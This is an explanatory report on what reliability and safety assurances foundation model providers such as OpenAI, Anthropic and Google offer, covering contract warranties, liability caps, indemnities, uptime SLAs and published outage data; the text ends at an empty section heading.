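# Reliability and Safety Assurances from Foundation Model Providers

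## The kinds of assurance a model provider can give

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses, from drafting letters to writing software. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *What are Foundation Models?*, from Stanford University's HAI institute, highlights their size (typically billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the use of one model as the base for many applications. Providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that develop these models and offer them to others.

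An assurance is any statement by a provider meant to give confidence that its model is dependable or safe, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A guarantee is an assurance that sets a standard and includes a remedy if the provider misses it. A press release that describes a model as the company's most dependable yet contains an assurance but not a guarantee. A contract clause that refunds part of the bill if the service is down for more than an hour in a month is a guarantee.

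### From provider to user

An individual who uses ChatGPT deals directly with the provider. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) form an agreement between that person and OpenAI, and separate terms govern business use.

A business can instead buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send requests to the model and receive answers. A business that builds the model into its own product or work in this way is called a deployer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a deployer may use the company's models to power products for its own customers and end users. Those people have a contract with the deployer, but the commercial terms do not give them one with Anthropic.

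A deployer may also get a model through a middleman, either a cloud company that hosts the model and sells access to it alongside storage and computing power, or a reseller that takes the order. The deployer then has to read the contracts to find out who has promised what to whom. For example, American government bodies can order Anthropic's services through the reseller Carahsoft, but the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for those orders is an agreement between Anthropic and the government buyer. When the middleman is a cloud company, it has its own contract with the provider, which the deployer does not sign and cannot prevent from changing. OpenAI and Microsoft revised theirs, including terms on OpenAI's API, in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), it was at least the third revision since the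 start of 2025.

The length of the chain matters because control over the product is split along it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), distinguished systems that a company builds in-house, systems that rely on another company's API, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes (trains further on narrower data) for a customer. With an API, the provider controls the model, the deployer controls the instructions and software around it, and the user controls the input. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) describes how these components produce "flow-on effects", in which a change or filter in one part alters how another part operates. A deployer's filter might remove a caution the model wrote, or a provider's update might break a format the deployer's software expects. In either case, the user cannot easily tell which company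 caused the fault.

A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* explains that under the EU's AI Act, a deployer may itself count as a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability has three parts: the service is available, its behavior stays consistent, and its answers are correct. Consistency means that an instruction that worked in March still works in June; a drop in quality after a change is called a regression. A provider can do well at one part and badly at another, since a service with no outages can still give wrong answers.

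Safety means that the model does not cause or enable serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into a computer system during a task. Even a perfectly reliable model could be unsafe, because it would help attackers as dependably as other users. A model can also be safe in this sense without being useful, for example if it refuses every request.

Reliability and safety overlap. A wrong dose in a medical record is an error of accuracy, so it belongs under reliability, but it can also injure a patient. How much harm an error does often depends on the setting, which the deployer chooses and the provider may know nothing about.

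### Nine assurances and three questions

It helps to ask whether each assurance sets a measurable standard, who can check whether the provider has met it, and what happens if the provider misses it.

Marketing claims are the hardest assurances to measure because words like "trusted" and "enterprise-grade" have no agreed standard. A benchmark score measures how well a model does on a fixed set of questions or tasks, but the result may not apply to other work. For example, a company whose customers ask about boiler repairs learns little from a model's score on graduate-level physics questions.

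A system card is a provider's published report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It mostly describes which tests were run before release and how the model did on them. Some providers also publish rules for how a model should behave, such as when to refuse and whose instructions take priority. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Readers can compare a model's behavior with these rules, but the rules state the provider's aims, which is a weaker assurance than a promise that the model will always comply.

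Safety frameworks are closer to conditional promises. In them, a company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Under the radar?* (2024), described such policies as structured approaches to making development and deployment decisions, driven by evaluations. The company normally writes the conditions, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results meet the conditions.

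A pledge to a government can set exact dates but leave nearly everything else vague. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic, and the president of OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reported that it calls for internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, a dedicated team to manage the controls, an outside auditor to verify them and an independent board committee to oversee the team's work.

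The companies and the administration agreed on the accord's first deadlines in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It is much easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than to judge the quality of the audit, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Some commitments are also firmer than others. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are "committed to having in place" the minimum standards but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date. Auditors also need a standard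 to audit against. The accord's signatories are supposed to develop some in regular meetings, and Deutscher mentions an existing one, which the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms.

Contract promises differ from all of these in that the other party can take a breach to court or arbitration. A warranty is a promise about the product itself. In its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", so the standard is only as precise as the documentation. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks changes in companies' terms, holds a successor to this agreement dated December 2025. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses when a third party brings a claim. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give API customers an indemnity against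 claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity does not apply in several cases, including where the customer has used the output "in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. This exclusion is awkward for deployers, since most of them combine a model's output with other software. A service level agreement (SLA) sets a measurable standard of service, usually uptime, and a remedy for missing it.

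| Assurance | Is the standard measurable? | Who can check? | What follows a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing claim | Seldom | Hardly anyone, without a figure | Lost trust; sometimes a case under consumer law |
| Benchmark score | Yes, for that test | Anyone with the test and access to the model | Embarrassment |
| System card | In part; it reports results more than it sets limits | Outsiders who can repeat the tests | Criticism, perhaps a correction |
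| Rules for model behaviour | In part; some rules are concrete | Anyone who can put requests to the model | The provider may retrain the model |
| Safety framework | In part; the company sets the thresholds | The company and any evaluators it lets in | Criticism, unless a law makes the policy binding |
| Pledge to a government | Dates, yes; quality, hardly | The government, and auditors if the company hires them | No set penalty if the pledge is voluntary |
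| Contract warranty | As far as the documentation is precise | The customer | A claim for breach, up to any liability cap |
| Indemnity | Yes: a claim of the listed kind | The two parties, then a court or arbitrator | The provider defends the claim and pays |
| SLA | Yes, usually a percentage of uptime | The customer, from its own logs | Usually a credit on the bill |

Only the last three rows can include guarantees. Even there, the strength of a remedy is a poor guide to its usefulness. An indemnity commits the provider to cover certain losses, but the ones OpenAI and Anthropic offer concern intellectual property, which is not what most people mean when they ask whether a model is safe.

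### A hospital buys a note-taking tool

Suppose a hospital in the United States buys an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The vendor has built it on OpenAI's API, which makes the vendor the deployer. A doctor says "fifteen milligrams", the draft has fifty, and nobody notices. The vendor's speech recognition may have transcribed the dose incorrectly, or the model may have introduced the error when drafting the note from a correct transcript.

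The hospital's staff can read everything the provider has published, including the benchmark scores, the system card and the safety framework. But these describe the model, which is one part of the tool the hospital bought. A system card does not show how the model performs with this vendor's microphone, transcription software and instructions.

Most of the contract promises are made only to the vendor. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI owed its warranty to its customer, which here is the vendor. The vendor was also "solely responsible" for judging whether output was accurate enough for its purpose. The intellectual property indemnity would not apply if the injured patient sued. The vendor, however, had to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the vendor's application, so if the patient sued OpenAI over the note, the vendor might have to pay.

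OpenAI agreed to give a customer a copy of its latest independent security audit on written request, at most once a year. The copy counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and the list of people with whom the customer could share it did not include the customer's own customers.

Health data covered by HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, needs a separate contract at each step of the supply chain. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) bars customers from using the services with protected health information unless they have a business associate agreement with OpenAI, which the vendor can sign. The Healthcare Addendum that OpenAI offers covers only "Eligible Services", among them a version of the API that retains no data. The hospital needs its own agreement with the vendor, and must either take the vendor's word that it has one with OpenAI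 or ask for proof.

If the vendor had built on Claude instead, Anthropic's terms would require it to warn its users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition, and leaves compliance with medical law to the customer. A tool that only writes up what the doctor said may fall within the intended use, but one that also suggests a diagnosis probably does not.

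The vendor can make its own promises to the hospital, and a careful hospital will ask for them. These promises are worth only as much as the vendor can afford to pay if it breaks them, because it may recover little from the provider.

An English hospital would have much the same duty. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells health service organisations to check that a tool has medical device certification where it needs it, and holds them responsible for deploying it safely. Suppliers on the official registry certify themselves, and NHS England doesn't endorse them and makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. The law firm Mills & Reeve, summarising the national guidance, adds that clinicians are responsible for the accuracy of the record and must review each draft before it goes in, so the doctor's review is the last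 safeguard against an error such as recording fifty milligrams instead of fifteen.

The hospital could instead buy directly from the provider. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, and a hospital that buys it can sign its own business associate agreement, which covers only eligible products. The hospital is then OpenAI's customer and has a contract it can enforce. Under the service terms, users must still always verify the product's output and must not rely on it primarily or solely in decisions about a patient.

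### What can test an assurance

A contract shows who bears a loss but not how often losses happen, and an excellent service can have a harsh disclaimer. Status pages and outage logs record downtime, but they usually come from the provider and may miss faults that affect only some customers. Engineering reports on particular failures give more detail because their writers can see inside the system, but the provider chooses which failures to write up.

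Independent experiments do not depend on that choice. A researcher can ask a model the same questions many times, or months apart, and count the errors. The result applies only to those questions and the version of the model tested. A deployer's finished product may perform better or worse than the model alone.

A single safety incident is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, but a count of incidents does not give a failure rate unless someone also knows how many times the model ran without trouble. Audits of public commitments compare what a company said it would do with what it can show it did. An auditor who has only public documents can mistake a lack of disclosure for a breach, or miss a breach that the company never disclosed. Court rulings settle whether a disclaimer holds against a particular claimant, under one country's law and on one set of facts.

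## What the contracts promise and disclaim

Providers publish their standard terms, so anyone can check what they promise. Four groups of researchers have compared such terms since 2023, and the two that looked for promises about quality found almost none.

### Promises about quality

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023). It found no guarantees in them, as all five developers offered their services "as is", meaning that the buyer accepts them with any faults, and disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. The institute was testing an argument about the EU's AI Act, that lawmakers need only regulate the companies that sell finished products because those companies will then demand information and guarantees from the providers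 whose models they build on.

The institute's text and table disagree about liability. According to the text, all five developers cap their liability at $200 or the price the customer paid, but the table shows a cap for all of them except Meta. These terms are three years old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced theirs.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, studied in more detail the terms that a consumer in the EU accepts. They covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, the Chinese service DeepSeek and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. They used copies of 21 documents archived on 6 November 2025 and drew up 59 questions, which two annotators answered separately for each service. The pairs disagreed in 86 cases, and in 57 of these only one annotator had reported anything. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms resolved each disagreement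 with the pair. That many disagreements among people reading closely to answer specific questions suggests that an ordinary user would struggle to understand the terms.

None of the six providers gave any assurance of performance, stability or accuracy, even to paying users, and none clearly described the features users would get. All six could change the service without notice, although they gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. The study examined only what these companies promise consumers by contract. It left out enterprise contracts, advertising and system cards, and did not measure how well the services work.

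The study is inconsistent about Google. One of its tables records a warranty disclaimer for all six services, but Pandit and colleagues also write that every provider except Google had an explicit "as is" disclaimer. Regional differences may explain this. In 2026 ConductAtlas captured two versions of Google's consumer terms, one with an "as is" disclaimer and one with a commitment to use "reasonable skill and care". If Europeans get the second version, they have slightly more than the usual disclaimer, because Google promises them a level of effort, though not a correct answer.

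### Who answers for the output

In the early months of ChatGPT, providers left the legal risk of a model's output almost entirely with the user. *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 services from several countries between January and March 2023, including generators of text, images, audio and video. It concluded that every service made the user liable if an output infringed copyright, although its table has "N/a" for three of the 13 (Google's Bard, CLOVA Studio and DeepL). Midjourney, an image generator, told users who knowingly infringed and cost it money that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you".

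Edwards and colleagues call this a "platformisation paradigm", in which providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, much as a social network does with its users' posts. The comparison is strained because the provider's own model generates the output.

Little had changed for consumers by November 2025. All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied made users liable for outputs as well as inputs. Users control only the input, while providers add hidden instructions to each request and run filters whose rules they do not publish. None of the services told users how to keep outputs within the rules, but all could suspend or close an account for a breach. Mistral also barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. The clause may have been meant for business customers, but the terms did not distinguish them from individuals.

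Providers also restrict high-stakes uses of model outputs. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the usage rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, collected in November 2025. All but DeepSeek had special requirements for high-stakes uses. Anthropic, for example, required a "human in the loop" (a person who oversees the model's work) and disclosure to the people affected in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and employment. OpenAI required human review before anyone automated high-stakes decisions in areas including housing, credit, migration and law enforcement. These rules protect the public if deployers follow them, and they also protect the provider because a deployer that skips the review has broken the contract.

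Davidson and colleagues point out that the health clauses are in tension with the companies' products. Despite its clause on diagnosis and treatment, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The same month, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which connects to clinical databases, while its terms classed healthcare as a high-risk use. Much of this work involves no diagnosis, so neither product flatly contradicts the terms, but a patient who has seen only the launch announcement probably expects more than the terms allow.

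### What a subscriber can claim

Under OpenAI's current consumer terms, which took effect in January 2026, users accept outputs at their "sole risk", and OpenAI's total liability is limited to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have the same $100 minimum but count only six months of payments. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could claim at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and someone on a free plan at most $100 from either.

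Anthropic's clause excludes direct damages as well as indirect ones, so if a court enforced it in full, there would be nothing left for the cap to limit. Users must also indemnify Anthropic against claims and legal costs related to their use of the service, even if they broke no rule, and the terms don't cap the amount. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

Both companies acknowledge that local law may override some of these clauses, and OpenAI has separate terms for people in Europe and the UK. Elsewhere, users must normally bring claims against OpenAI through individual arbitration rather than a class action, though small claims courts can hear claims that qualify. New users have 30 days to opt out of arbitration.

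### What a business customer can claim

Business customers get slightly more, mainly OpenAI's 2025 warranty that its services will match their documentation. However, OpenAI does not guarantee that the services will meet the customer's requirements, that content will be accurate or that defects will be corrected. If the documentation states that replies will come in a particular data format, a reply in the wrong format might breach the warranty if the fault is serious enough to count as material, but a wrong number in a correctly formatted reply would not breach it.

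In its commercial terms, Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter the agreement and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. It disclaims any promise that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. Google disclaims all warranties for its cloud services as far as the law allows, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

All three companies cap their liability to business customers at 12 months of fees. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence (carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake) and willful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) records the same exceptions in the version of the agreement dated 1 January 2026. Anthropic's terms have no exception for gross negligence, but the cap applies only as far as the law permits.

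OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude most kinds of indirect loss, including lost profits. A direct loss is roughly one that follows immediately from the fault, such as the cost of redoing the work. An indirect loss is a later consequence, such as losing customers because of the fault. The parties often dispute whether a loss is direct or indirect, and a business's indirect losses can easily exceed its direct ones.

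The two companies differ more in what they require of customers. Under the 2025 agreement, customers must indemnify OpenAI for claims over both their applications and their content, which includes the model's output. So if a deployer's chatbot outputs a false criminal record for a real person, and that person sues OpenAI, the deployer may have to pay for OpenAI's defense. Anthropic's commercial customers must indemnify it only for claims related to their inputs and data or to use that breaks its rules. This is much narrower than in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had the widest indemnity of the five developers and required business customers to cover essentially any claim related to their access.

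### Copyright

Providers have also changed their copyright terms substantially. Three years after Edwards and colleagues found that users carried the risk, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all indemnify paying business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Anthropic's indemnity explicitly includes the data used to train the model, and Google Cloud's also covers claims over training data. OpenAI and Anthropic exempt these indemnities from their liability caps, and OpenAI agreed in its 2025 agreement not to materially reduce the protection for outputs without the customer's written consent.

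These guarantees are real but narrow. OpenAI will not pay if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, had no right to use the input, or switched off or ignored a relevant filter or citation feature. It also excludes beta services and a feature that creates synthetic voices from text prompts. The clause for ChatGPT covers the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions but does not mention ChatGPT Business. Anthropic excludes claims about patented inventions in an output, so a software company that ships code written by Claude has no cover if the code uses someone else's patented method.

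Google's indemnity depends on which product the customer used. Google Cloud publishes a list of covered services, which includes the generally available versions of Gemini and of its image and video models on Vertex AI. Preview versions of these models are not on the list. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces part of the contract wording, which requires the customer to have paid for the service rather than used it for free or with credits.

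If an advertising agency pays for Google's image model, generates a picture for a poster, and is sued by a photographer for copyright infringement, Google should defend the claim. If a drinks company sues because the picture resembles its logo, Google doesn't have to defend the agency, because the indemnity excludes trademark claims over the use of an output in trade. The agency also loses the indemnity if it keeps using the picture after the photographer writes to complain.

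The reasons why these indemnities stop at intellectual property are largely commercial.

### Clauses on agents

An agent is a model that answers questions and also takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or buying things. Anthropic's consumer terms call these "Actions" and make the user responsible for all of them. They also warn that Actions may contain errors or fail to operate as the user intended. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity under the customer's account, which seems to include whatever an agent does there.

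OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what its agentic features do and share on their behalf, and for supervising them as closely as the task requires. Users are also responsible for purchases. If an agent books two hotel rooms instead of one, the user has to notice the error and raise it with the bank or payment provider.

Both companies rely on the user to check the model's work, which makes less sense for actions than for text. A person can read a draft email before sending it. Once an agent has sent the email or deleted a folder, the user can only discover the damage. The user can tell the agent to ask permission before each step, but an agent that asks constantly saves much less time, so users have a strong incentive to skip the supervision the contract requires.

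### A $5 million error on a $50,000 contract

Suppose a deployer that sells building materials pays $50,000 a year for access to a model and uses it to quote prices. One weekend the model quotes the price of one brick for a whole pallet. Customers place large orders, and the deployer loses $2 million by honoring them. Its suppliers then lose confidence and withdraw from deals that would have earned it another $3 million.

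With a cap of 12 months' fees, the deployer can recover at most $50,000, or 1% of its $5 million loss. It will probably get less. To recover anything, it needs a valid claim, based on a breach of contract or some other legal ground, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that a price in an output will be right. The contracts also exclude losses like the $3 million in lost deals, and the provider's lawyers might argue that they exclude the other $2 million too.

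The cap also depends on timing, because OpenAI counts what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. If the deployer had signed up only three months before the event and spent at an even rate, the cap would be $12,500. To raise the cap to $5 million, the deployer would have to spend $5 million a year on the service, a hundred times what it needs.

How much a deployer can recover depends more on the source of the loss than on its size. The table shows what the deployer could recover for a $5 million loss from different sources.

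| How the $5 million arises | From OpenAI (2025 agreement) | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Profits lost through a wrong answer | Nothing, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted willfully | Nothing |
| Direct costs of a wrong answer | Up to $50,000, if the deployer can show a breach; no cap for gross negligence | Up to $50,000, if the deployer has a valid claim |
| A copyright judgment over the model's output | All of it, if no exclusion applies | All of it, if no exclusion applies |
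| A judgment for someone injured by the deployer's product | No indemnity; the deployer may also have to cover OpenAI's losses | No indemnity; the deployer covers Anthropic's losses only if the claim relates to its inputs, its data or a breach of the usage rules |

The liability caps apply to both parties, but neither party's indemnities are capped. A deployer with a $50,000 contract could therefore owe OpenAI millions of dollars over a claim about the deployer's application, while OpenAI would normally owe the deployer no more than $50,000 for a wrong answer from its model.

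### Are these clauses ordinary in software?

As a provider could point out, software companies have long written largely similar contracts. Loos and Luzak, whose work Pandit and colleagues summarise, found limits on liability and rights to change the service unilaterally in the terms of Google, Facebook and Twitter in 2016. Edwards and colleagues found that the AI providers' clauses on jurisdiction differed little from those in standard American consumer contracts.

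ConductAtlas classes OpenAI's exceptions to its liability cap as a common type of provision, found on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks (about 82%). The category is very loose, though, and its examples include a clause in which the telehealth company Teladoc disclaims liability for information on linked websites. The count therefore shows that companies often limit their liability somehow, but not that most of them use a 12-month cap.

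Google's cloud agreement allows a better comparison because it covers both AI models and conventional services. Google Cloud Platform includes storage and computing as well as Gemini, and the agreement limits each side's liability for it to the fees the customer paid for those services in the 12 months before the event that gave rise to the liability. The same limit applies to Workspace, Google's email and office software. Google caps its liability for free services at $5,000. A company therefore faces the same kind of cap whether it loses money through a fault in Google's storage or a wrong answer from Gemini.

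Companies attach disclaimers like those for AI services to email and storage, which work well nearly all the time. A disclaimer is therefore poor evidence that a product is bad, even if it does let the provider avoid responsibility. This counts against one of Pandit and colleagues' conclusions, that either the AI services cannot reach a good standard or the providers use disclaimers to avoid their duties under EU consumer law.

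The terms do differ on notice and termination. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google's cloud terms require Google to give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or a material function. Anthropic can end its commercial agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. If an update materially reduces what its service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave.

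Bargaining power may matter as much as the type of product. A large customer may get better terms than these standard ones in a private contract. OpenAI, for instance, has a separate version of its terms for US government buyers. The Future of Life Institute argued that most deployers are small or medium-sized companies, which probably cannot negotiate.

The larger difference is that the common promise to match the documentation covers less for a model than for a storage service. A storage company's documentation describes a correct result, in which the customer gets back the file it stored. A promise to match that documentation covers most of what the customer is paying for, and the customer's software can easily compare the two files. A model's documentation describes how to send a request and what features are available, but it cannot list the right answer to every question. The same promise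 therefore doesn't cover whether the answer is true, which is what most customers care about.

The AI providers fill this gap by requiring customers to check the output. Anthropic requires its business customers to give their users a kind of warning that a storage company has no reason to demand. Checking is easy for some tasks, such as code that either passes or fails a test. Properly checking a legal summary may mean rereading the whole case, which leaves the customer doing most of the work despite having paid for the model.

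## Outages, uptime promises and withdrawn models

Software can easily check uptime, unlike the truth of an answer. But few of the AI providers' customers have an uptime guarantee, and a customer can lose access to a model for weeks while the published uptime stays above 99%.

### How an uptime SLA works

An uptime SLA sets the share of a period, usually a month, in which the service must be available:

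uptime = (total minutes − minutes of downtime) ÷ total minutes × 100%

Over a 30-day month, an uptime standard of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours and 99% allows 7.2 hours. A provider can meet the standard even if all of that downtime comes in a single outage during working hours.

Some services measure uptime by requests instead of minutes. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), three Microsoft engineers, describe this method in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. Uptime is the number of successful requests divided by all valid requests, excluding failures on the customer's side. An outage at a busy hour therefore lowers the figure more than an equally long one at night.

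When a provider misses its uptime promise, the usual remedy is a service credit, which, like a liability cap, depends on the customer's bill and not on its loss. For OpenAI models sold through its Azure cloud, Microsoft credits 10% of the month's charge if uptime falls below 99.9% and 25% if it falls below 99%, according to Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that helps companies negotiate software contracts. A deployer that spends $50,000 a year, or about $4,170 a month, would receive about $417 for a six-hour outage and about $1,040 for an eight-hour outage.

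The definition of downtime matters as much as the percentage. Azure's uptime figure measures only whether the service answered, so a reply that takes a minute counts the same as one that takes a second. A separate speed standard applies to customers who reserve capacity. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, reports that credits don't cover failures of the content filter, the software that blocks harmful requests and replies, and that most claims for credits fail because customers haven't kept the records to prove a breach. The consultancy sells help with this problem, but its advice to log every failed request is sound.

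### Which customers get a guarantee

OpenAI offers a 99.9% uptime SLA to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance. Under OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, one unit of capacity on GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day for at least 30 days, so the cheapest guarantee on that model costs $22,500. The tier's speed standard for GPT-5.5 is more than 50 tokens a second, 99% of the time. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) OpenAI measures speed by the median request in each five-minute period, so almost half the requests in a period can be slower without counting as a miss.

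Providers promise pay-as-you-go customers much less. OpenAI's *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?* says the company "will be publishing SLAs" and refers customers to its status page. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* found no uptime guarantee or service credits in the standard enterprise terms of either OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic describes the availability of its standard API as "best-effort". Anthropic's *Service tiers* also describes a Priority Tier that "targets" 99.5% uptime, but the company no longer sells it. Existing Priority Tier commitments do not cover some models, including Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in its faster paid mode, although it says eligible enterprise agreements may include credits for missed speed targets on earlier models. Customers of both companies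 may therefore have to accept a weaker promise if they want the newest models.

A speed guarantee is also hard to verify. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a customer complained that neither the API's replies nor the usage dashboard showed the figures needed to check the guarantee. An OpenAI employee replied that whether a customer has such an SLA depends on the contract, and that those who do are typically larger customers. Customers can time their own requests, but their measurements include internet delays between them and OpenAI.

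### What the status pages record

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their uptime whether or not a customer has a guarantee. The table converts these figures into hours. It draws on the two companies' status pages (OpenAI, *System status*, 2026; Anthropic, 2026), the September figures that Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* took from those pages, and an April figure from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026).

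| Service | Period | Published uptime | Downtime over 90 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI APIs | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |
| ChatGPT | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | about 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
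| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.4% | 13 hours |

OpenAI's APIs exceeded 99.9% uptime in both periods, so many customers without the guarantee still got the service it describes. Anthropic's API stayed well below 99.9% throughout, and Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the April figure substandard for enterprise use. The gap narrowed over the summer as Claude's uptime rose and ChatGPT's fell.

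These percentages are averages, and the way a company averages can change the result a good deal. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that OpenAI counted a partial outage, which affects a relatively small share of users, as 30% as bad as a major one:

scaled downtime = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes

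This formula counts a three-hour partial outage as 54 minutes. Chu and colleagues applied it to every service they studied. Between July 2023 and August 2024, Anthropic recorded 1,675 minutes of outages on its API, all of them partial. Average uptime was 99.92% with the discount and would have been about 99.72% without it, below a 99.9% standard. The discount is reasonable for estimating an average user's experience, but the minority of customers affected by a three-hour partial outage lose the full three hours.

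OpenAI's status page warns that its uptime figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. The company's incident list suggests far more downtime than those figures do. *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), a tally of that list by the monitoring firm Pingoru, found that OpenAI had at least one open incident for 433 of the 744 hours in July 2026, or 58%. That total greatly overstates downtime, because many incidents affect only one feature, such as billing, and an incident can stay open long after service has recovered for most users.

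### Causes and recovery times

Chu and colleagues collected all 542 public incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to the end of August 2024 and matched them with outage records for eight services. The median incident took 1.32 hours to resolve for ChatGPT and 0.93 hours for Claude, but Claude had incidents slightly more often. Each provider resolved more than 90% of its incidents within 10 hours, and between 5% and 8% lasted more than a day.

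Incidents at all three companies peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays. An office that uses the services only during American working hours probably sees worse availability than the weekly average.

Only about 6% of the providers' reports included a postmortem, a written account of what caused the problem. One such report covered a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. OpenAI's engineers took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the problem and 10 minutes to put a fix in place.

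*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study from inside Microsoft, examined the company's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. It attributed 27.2% of the severe ones to infrastructure such as worn-out chips and network faults, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to bugs in code, 14.1% to the way customers used the service and 12.7% to operator mistakes. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of all Microsoft's AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in its other cloud services. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to mitigate on average, though Microsoft withheld the actual times.

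Nearly half of the AI services in that study were still in development or preview, which may explain much of the difference. The main symptom in 14.5% of the severe incidents was an invalid output or a faulty content filter. An SLA that measures only whether the service responded would miss most of these incidents.

Ranganathan and colleagues studied a later period, from April to June 2025, in which Microsoft's platform for running AI models had 156 severe incidents. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs users' requests through it. Of these, 40% were timeouts, in which a request took too long, and 29% came from a lack of memory or other resources. Infrastructure caused about 20% of all 156 incidents. Monitors caught 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, which looks better than the earlier study's result, though the two samples differ.

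A quarter of April's severe incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of May's took more than about 49 hours. These times are not directly comparable with the much shorter ones Chu and colleagues found. Microsoft's engineers counted from the onset of the fault, while the times in public reports start when the provider announces that it is investigating. The engineers also left out minor incidents. And 96% of the 156 incidents affected a single endpoint (an address to which customers send requests), so many of them might never appear on a public status page.

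### Why user reports are a weak measure

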